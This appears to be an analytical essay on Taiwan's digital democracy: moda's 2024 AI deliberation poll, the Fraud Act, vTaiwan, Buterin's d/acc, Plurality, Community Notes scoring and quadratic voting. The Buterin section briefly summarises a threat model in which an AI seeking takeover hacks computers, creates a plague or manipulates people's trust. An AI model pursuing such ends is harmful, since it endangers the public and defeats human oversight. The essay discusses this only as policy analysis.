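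Most of the changes were small. The 2.6-point rise in support for detecting AI-made content amounts to about 11 people out of 436. Support fell for most of the proposals, which moda attributes to people becoming more cautious as they learned how complicated the subject was. Support also started close to 90 percent, so it had more room to fall than to rise.

The exception is the disclosure of algorithms, where support fell from about 83 percent to 56 percent, a net change of roughly 120 people in one afternoon. This drop is the best evidence that the discussion mattered, yet moda's summary neither mentions nor explains it. Perhaps support fell because participants heard that disclosure would help people game the platforms or would expose trade secrets.

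People also answered slightly more factual questions correctly, 3.97 on average, up from 3.48. The share who saw benefits from AI in their daily lives rose, as did the share who saw harms. Trust in moda, which had commissioned the event, rose by 9 points to 68 percent. moda reports no comparison group that took the survey twice without the discussion, so some of these shifts might have happened anyway.

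### The meeting with the companies

On 17 April Tang took the results to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, records three requests: to mark AI interactions and cite sources, suspend users who persistently post deceptive content, and put a watermark or signature of origin on AI-made material.

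The companies mostly described what they were already doing. Google had launched a tool for labelling altered YouTube videos in March, but its representative could not say when penalties for ignoring it would begin. OpenAI attached data about their origin to its images but admitted that a screenshot would remove the data. Meta agreed that labels were important but pointed out that AI-made content is not necessarily harmful. Microsoft's technology chief was on a high-speed train, so the company sent most of its answers later in writing.

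Tang also wanted the companies to let moda's AI evaluation centre test their models, and gave the example of checking whether a model translates "potato" with the word used in Taiwan or the one used in China. The centre had opened in December 2023, before the poll, in which about 88 percent of participants supported adding information integrity to its criteria. OpenAI was open to giving the centre access through its existing programme for researchers. Meta's models were already free to download, and its representative offered to show the centre's standards to the product team. Google was worried about privacy and trade secrets, so it preferred to publish documentation about its models and promised only to pass on Tang's request for early access. *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Is Committed to Promoting Trustworthy AI*, published by moda, described these responses as a "positive attitude"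 from all the companies and "preliminary agreement" from two.

### Did the poll produce the Fraud Act?

When the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act took effect on 31 July 2024, advertisements using fake celebrities to sell bogus investments were widespread on Facebook and YouTube. The Act requires large platforms to verify who their advertisers are, and each advertisement must show who placed it and who paid for it. Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan* explains that platforms must also make disclosures when an advertisement shows a person's likeness made with AI.

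Tang has since presented this law, and an earlier one on digital signatures, as results of the poll. Tang told Sun, in *doing DOGE right (ft. audrey tang)*, that moda had organised the assembly to solve the problem of fraudulent advertisements, and that more than 85 percent considered identity checks for advertisers proportionate. In an interview on archive.tw, Tang said that most participants wanted to make platforms liable for losses from unsigned advertisements, and to slow connections to TikTok's owner if it refused. In an undated talk, Tang said that more than 85 percent were happy with "this bundle of policies" and that "it became law".

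The published survey doesn't match this account. Its four topics were about AI and information integrity, and none of the items moda reported covers advertisers' identities, liability for scams or slower connections. The results moda reported also don't include a vote on a bundle, and its figures of about 85 percent are for other proposals.

Tang may be describing what people said in their groups. Four days after the poll, in a conversation on archive.tw (2024), Tang said that participants had broadly favoured digital signatures for advertisements and more oversight of large platforms, so the subject probably came up. But in the same conversation Tang said that the signature bill was already in the legislature with the support of all three parties. The cabinet had approved the bill on 29 February (Focus Taiwan, 2024), more than three weeks before the deliberation, and it passed on 30 April.

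The assembly is more likely to have influenced the Fraud Act, since the cabinet did not approve that package until 9 May. Even so, moda was already planning identity checks for advertisers four days after the poll. The survey and the Act match most closely on labelling AI-made content, which about 92 percent had favoured before the discussion started. The government would have learned the same thing from an ordinary opinion poll. The assembly may well have helped ministers argue that the public supported them, but it is unlikely to have been the source of either law.

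The Act is also looser than Tang's plan. Tang had said that advertisers would have to use digital signatures issued by the state or an approved authority. The final rules allow several other methods, including appearing in person, according to the Taipei Times (2024). In May 2025 moda imposed the first penalty, and the Taipei Times reported that Meta would pay NT$1 million for two breaches of the duty to disclose advertisers.

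Tang says, citing official sources, that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent in 2025 and that the problem is "all but solved". That drop is impressive if the figure is right, but it covers only one kind of scam. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) is more cautious, and its demands on platforms for 2026 include better detection of fraudulent advertisements and stricter identity checks for high-risk accounts, according to *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*.

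### vTaiwan's questions about the Act

vTaiwan, by then running without government support, worried about the powers the Act gave the state. Losses from fraud were so large, Cui said, that lawmakers had tended to push human rights aside. In December 2024 the volunteers held a public discussion of the conflict between crime prevention and rights. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a community of five to seven active contributors whose events draw about 50 people, most of them aged 20 to 40 and well educated.

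Because it has so few volunteers, vTaiwan relies on language models. After people vote in Polis, a model summarises what each opinion group believes and where the groups disagree most, and the volunteers take those disagreements into a live discussion. Participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate.

At the fraud event, vTaiwan also had a model polish people's statements to remove offensive or emotional wording. One statement used the word 車手, literally "driver", which is also slang for someone who withdraws scam proceeds from cash machines. The model replaced it with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused local participants. This is a more serious fault than a clumsy summary because people in Polis vote on the exact wording, so votes on a rewritten statement don't show what they thought of the original. One participant did say that AI had helped her put fragmented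 thoughts in order, but only she, not the people voting, could check the result against what she had meant.

Some members of the ruling party took an interest in the discussion. vTaiwan also posted a proposal on Join about the Act. The proposal passed the threshold for an official response and led to plans for a follow-up meeting in October 2025.

The volunteers had a less direct way to influence the AI Basic Act, Taiwan's general law on AI. In March 2025 they presented findings from their December event to the National Human Rights Commission, and Cui says some of these appeared in the commission's recommendations on the draft. The legislature passed the act on 23 December 2025, and it is now in force. Cui does not identify any clause that changed because of vTaiwan's input.

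## Taiwan as a model of democratic and defensive technology

vTaiwan's small part in the AI Basic Act is a long way from what foreign admirers claim for Taiwan. Buterin is mainly interested in technology that protects people without concentrating power, and Weyl in technology that makes democracy work better. Both know Tang well, and much of the evidence that Taiwan has succeeded comes from Tang and Weyl themselves.

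### Buterin's case for defensive technology

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) proposed "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential". He thinks technology has done far more good than harm, but that it matters which technologies people speed up. If defending is easier than attacking, people have less need of a strong central power to protect them, and such a power can become a danger itself. His example is Switzerland, a very decentralised country whose mountains helped it survive. He wants developers to work on things like air filtering, vaccines that anyone can manufacture and more secure computers.

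Buterin divides digital defence according to how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that a hacker who empties a stranger's account is in the wrong, but people often disagree about what counts as misinformation. He calls protection against misinformation "info-defense", which includes Community Notes. Polis doesn't quite fit, because it helps well-meaning people to agree instead of protecting them from anyone. Buterin admits that critics could accuse him of "shoehorning" if he called helping people agree a form of defence, and suggests "democracy acceleration" instead.

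The essay never mentions Taiwan. Buterin concedes that these tools do not yet address superintelligent AI, "the big elephant in the room". They might improve the governance of organisations that build AI. He proposes to address superintelligence by tying AI closely to human minds, eventually through brain-computer interfaces.

A little over a year later, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, argued that info-defense could contribute to AI safety. An AI trying to take over might hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or distrust each other, and information tools could help against persuasion. Buterin also addressed the strongest criticism of his first essay, that defences might take decades to build and dangerous AI only a few years. He supported legal liability for harm and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to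 99 percent for a year or two.

Buterin's 2025 essay mentions Taiwan once, as a place that was experimenting with liability for false advertising. He seems to mean the rules on scam advertisements. Tang explained on archive.tw that under these rules, a platform that knows about a deepfake investment scam and leaves it up for more than 24 hours becomes liable for the victims' losses. This law is defensive, but it depends on a state to enforce it, so it does little to show that people can defend themselves without a central authority.

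In December 2025 Buterin criticised the European Union's Digital Services Act for trying to leave "no space" for controversial speech. Shahid (2025) reported in *Vitalik Buterin Slams EU's 'No-Space' Digital Rules* that he wanted regulators to limit how far algorithms spread harmful material. In its account, the crypto exchange MEXC added that Taiwan offers a practical model for such regulation, but it is unclear from the wording whether Buterin made that comparison.

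### Weyl and Tang's alternative

In the Dailymotion interview *Is Technology at War With Democracy?*, Weyl recalls meeting Tang through Buterin in 2018. Weyl and Tang's book *Plurality* (2024) had many contributors. Buterin supplied an example for the book and endorsed it, and the Social Science Research Council reproduces his endorsement.

An early chapter, *A Widening Gulf*, borrows from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that free societies live in a narrow corridor between social collapse and authoritarian rule. Weyl and Tang argue that technology is squeezing the corridor from both sides. Social media and cryptocurrencies weaken social ties and shared rules, while AI and surveillance let small groups control large ones. The chapter then describes three ideologies, with names taken from the computer game *Civilization VI*:

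- Technocracy expects AI to make goods abundant. A small elite would keep control of the technology, and everyone else would receive a basic income.
- Libertarianism trusts in cryptography, markets and the freedom to leave a system one dislikes.
- Digital democracy uses technology to learn what many different groups want and to help them cooperate without becoming alike.

Weyl and Tang say that Taiwan has gone further towards the third than anywhere else. Tang told Chatham House that in Taiwan "democracy is just a set of technologies", which people can presumably improve like any others.

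*Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (Buterin, 2024) illustrates the practical difference with g0v's practice of forking government websites. A libertarian might found a new community with its own rules, whereas g0v's volunteers want the government to merge their changes, so everyone stays in the same society.

Buterin likes most of this, but he thinks "Plurality" covers several ideas that people could accept or reject separately. The book says little about some ideas being better than others, so he would add prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and lose money when they are wrong. He also finds its goals modest. Weyl and Tang hope to raise economic output by 10 percent through better workplaces, for example, while Buterin wants a future thousands of times better than the present. He is most hopeful about trying these methods in social media, blockchain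 communities and local government, and does not list national governments.

Tang has since applied the argument to AI, saying that the communities an AI system affects should align it, rather than a few companies from the top down. Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*, written after a visit in August 2025, quotes Tang's view that generative AI belongs "on the defending side", where it can help children to research a subject and reach a balanced view. Tang's proposal is a reasonable answer to who should choose an AI's values, but it doesn't explain how developers could make a superintelligent system keep to those values, the problem Buterin had left open.

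### How Community Notes picks a note

On X, volunteers write notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm tries to explain every rating with a simple sum:

predicted rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The software receives no information about raters' politics. It looks for the values that best reproduce people's ratings, with a penalty for large values. Raters who keep disagreeing end up at opposite ends of a line. The penalty is heavier on a rater's generosity and a note's helpfulness than on a rater's position and a note's slant, so the software attributes ratings to shared viewpoint where it can. A note gets a high helpfulness score only if people at both ends of the line like it.

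In an invented example, 90 raters are at +1 on the line, 10 are at −1, and the average rating across all notes is 0.3. All 90 find note A helpful and all 10 find it unhelpful. Ignoring the penalties and the raters' generosity, the best fit gives note A a slant of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0.2, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. At each end, 80 percent of raters find note B helpful, so its slant is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. X has generally required a helpfulness score of about 0.4, so only note B would appear under the post, even though more raters found note A helpful.

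Polis scores depend on how the software divides people into groups. Community Notes avoids this by placing everyone on a continuous line, but a single line can't represent disagreements that cut across the main one. Weyl and Tang would like platforms to map many communities instead. Polis's results give people a map to discuss, while Community Notes's results determine whether millions of users see a note. Buterin considers the underlying ideas very similar, but associates Community Notes with hostile settings and Polis with cooperative ones.

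Under either system, a true statement that only one side accepts ranks low. This makes Community Notes less useful as a defence on the most bitterly disputed subjects, where one side may reject any correction.

There is still a good argument for counting bridging as defence. Tang said in March 2024, on archive.tw, that much foreign manipulation of Taiwan was now meant to make people hate each other, using messages that were not necessarily false. Fact-checkers can do little about messages that are true but inflammatory, whereas a tool that shows opponents what they agree on might help. If Tang is right, the case for calling Polis defensive is stronger than Buterin allowed in 2023. But the successes of Community Notes on X are not evidence for the Taiwanese model, because Taiwan did not build Community Notes.

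### Ninety-nine points in the Presidential Hackathon

Quadratic voting is the clearest example of Weyl's ideas entering Taiwanese government. Weyl and Tang introduced it to the Presidential Hackathon. Tang, who was on the board of the RadicalxChange foundation, said on archive.tw that the method came from the RadicalxChange movement. The foundation's *Taiwan Grassroots Digital Democracy That Works* lists Taiwan's participation platforms among its successes.

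Each voter receives 99 points, and casting *n* votes for one project takes *n*² points. As Tang explained on archive.tw, a voter can give a single project at most nine votes, which uses 81 points and leaves 18. Giving four votes to a second project and one to a third would use 17 of those. The first vote for a project takes one point, the second takes three more and the ninth takes 17 more. Voters can therefore show that they care strongly about a project, but each extra vote takes more points than the last. Someone who gave one vote each to 99 projects would cast 99 votes, compared with at most nine for someone who backed only one.

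Tang expected people to dislike wasting their leftover points, which would give them a reason to look at other projects. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, the chapter of *Plurality* on Taiwan's programmes, adds that nearly everyone had likely supported at least one winner. The winners' trophy was a tiny projector that showed the president handing them the award, and they could use it to persuade reluctant agencies to cooperate.

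The system assumes that people vote independently. Two friends with different favourites could each give nine votes to their own. If they instead agree to give seven votes to each project, each friend spends 98 points and each project gets 14 votes. *Plurality* proposes to discount votes from people who act alike, so that a group of 10,000 who always agree would count as 100 people. Buterin would use the votes to detect such groups and give less weight to pairs of people who agree on almost everything, but he says nobody has yet found an ideal method. A contest between data projects offers little reward for cheating, so the hackathon can't show how well quadratic voting would work in an election.

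### The evidence on defence

Cofacts, a volunteer fact-checking project that grew out of g0v, has stronger evidence behind it than Taiwan's other defensive tools. People forward a suspicious message to it, often from a private chat, and volunteers write a public reply with their sources. The next person who forwards the same message can get that reply at once. Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman compared crowdsourced with professional fact-checking. According to Plurality's summary, the volunteers typically replied faster and more engagingly than the professionals, and were just as accurate. These results don't show how many people changed their minds, or whether a rumour spread less because someone had answered it.

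Broader claims about Taiwan's defences against election disinformation are harder to test, because there is no comparison in which voters faced the same campaign without the fact-checkers. In archive.tw's *Interview with Rana Foroohar* (2020), Tang presented the fact-checking system from that year's presidential election as a good example of many initiatives working together. Quirk's *Lawfare in the Disinformation Age* (2021) concludes that Taiwan effectively countered Chinese disinformation in that election through efforts across the whole of society. *Plurality* reports that a Chinese campaign of unprecedented size failed to polarise or noticeably sway the January 2024 election.

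*Plurality* itself cites another explanation. The political scientists Fin Bauer and Kimberly Wilson found that foreign manipulation tends to unite Taiwanese people against outside interference instead of deepening their party divisions. Voters who already distrust Beijing may need less help from software to resist manipulation.

In early 2020, when masks were running short, a programmer named Howard Wu led volunteers who used official data to build the mask map, which showed where masks were available. The map spared people wasted trips but didn't increase the supply. A talk on Coconote, apparently Tang's, describes how the open data also helped officials find a fault in the distribution system and change it. Uptake had peaked at 70 percent, and many of those still missing out were young people who finished work after the pharmacies had closed. The government then worked with convenience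 stores so that people could collect masks at any hour. The talk doesn't give the uptake afterwards.

*Plurality* connects the map with widespread mask-wearing by mid-February 2020 and with Taiwan's 12 deaths from Covid-19 up to April 2021. The deaths were counted, but the map's effect on that number is a guess. Taiwan had other advantages, since it is an island, restricted travel early, and had an epidemiologist as vice-president. Most contact tracing used traditional methods. Taiwan did much less well after mid-2021, when vaccines mattered most.

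The evidence for "humor over rumor", the policy of answering false stories quickly with a joke, is anecdotal. When a rumour spread that mask production would cause a shortage of toilet paper, Premier Su Tseng-chang circulated a picture of himself wiggling his bottom. Many people remember the joke, and it may well have helped. But *Plurality* gives no figures on panic buying before and after it, and full shelves would also have calmed shoppers.

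Plurality also lists Taiwan's low unemployment, safe streets and high democracy rankings, but says that tracing their causes is beyond its scope. These figures show that an intensely digital society can be prosperous and free, but they can't show that g0v or Polis caused this.

### vTaiwan's legislative record

By vTaiwan's own count, it had taken up 26 issues by 2018, and 80 percent had led to "decisive government action". In 2024, *Plurality* put the number at 28 and said that 80 percent had led to "legislative action". Both counts come from people involved in vTaiwan. The second claim is stronger, because a government can act decisively without passing a law. It can also do so without following participants' recommendations, as Uber's later troubles showed.

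If both counts are right, vTaiwan completed only about two more issues in six years. Jason Hsu, a former opposition legislator, has said that no major decision has used it since.

Beth Noveck argues that such projects suffer when they don't bind governments. Her criticism fits vTaiwan better than she allowed in 2018, because an agency that expects an unwelcome answer can decline to take part.

When Noveck's colleague Dane Gambrell asked about this in a conversation on archive.tw (2020), Tang said that vTaiwan had produced Taiwan's "sandboxes", which let companies test products such as self-driving vehicles under relaxed rules, and that most of the activity had moved there. This is a fair defence of vTaiwan's influence but a weaker defence of public participation, since a sandbox mainly involves companies, officials and other organised interests.

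A chat archive from g0v (2024) shows a vTaiwan volunteer finding a draft of *Plurality* that described "a relative decline of the platform recently" and asking whether others wanted to help revise it. The draft attributed the decline to the effort required, the lack of any duty on the government to respond, and the narrow range of subjects. The published chapter keeps all three reasons, but it first says that participation fell after Covid-19 interrupted face-to-face meetings, and it calls vTaiwan "a living organism". The pandemic probably did harm a process built on weekly meetings, but Tang was already describing the move away from vTaiwan in the conversation on 28 January 2020, before the pandemic had disrupted them.

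*Plurality* puts vTaiwan's peak at about 200,000 users. By 2025 a handful of volunteers were keeping it going. They can still organise a useful discussion, as they did on the Fraud Act, but few countries would consider this a working part of their democracy.

### Easy issues and hard ones

Most of vTaiwan's subjects concerned the internet or new technology, such as ride-hailing, financial technology and intimate images shared without consent. People disagreed about them, sometimes angrily, but Taiwan's political parties had not spent decades defining themselves by these disagreements. None of these subjects involved relations with China, the main division in Taiwanese politics.

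*Plurality* describes how Taiwan settled one deeper conflict, over same-sex marriage. In 2017 the Constitutional Court ordered the government to legalise same-sex marriage within two years, and the following year a referendum on the question failed. Many opponents worried that marriage would bind their extended families together, while most young couples wanted only to marry each other. The government passed a law that legalised the marriages without binding the families together. Bridging is meant to find solutions like this, but Taiwan reached this one through a court, a referendum and a legislature.

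vTaiwan's volunteers did approach partisan conflict more directly before the 2020 election, when, according to Tang, they paired supporters of rival candidates to meet in person. Tang gave no results. The case for vTaiwan's method is therefore strongest for new questions on which people have not yet taken firm sides. Some questions about AI are still like that.

Local governments elsewhere have tried Polis on everyday matters. In early 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, used it to ask residents of the Bowling Green area what they wanted for the next 25 years. By the organisers' count, nearly 8,000 people proposed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, far more than in Taiwan's Uber consultation. More than half of the ideas won at least 80 percent agreement. But the county was collecting ideas for a long-term plan, so residents could support better health care and more restaurants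 without deciding what to give up for them.
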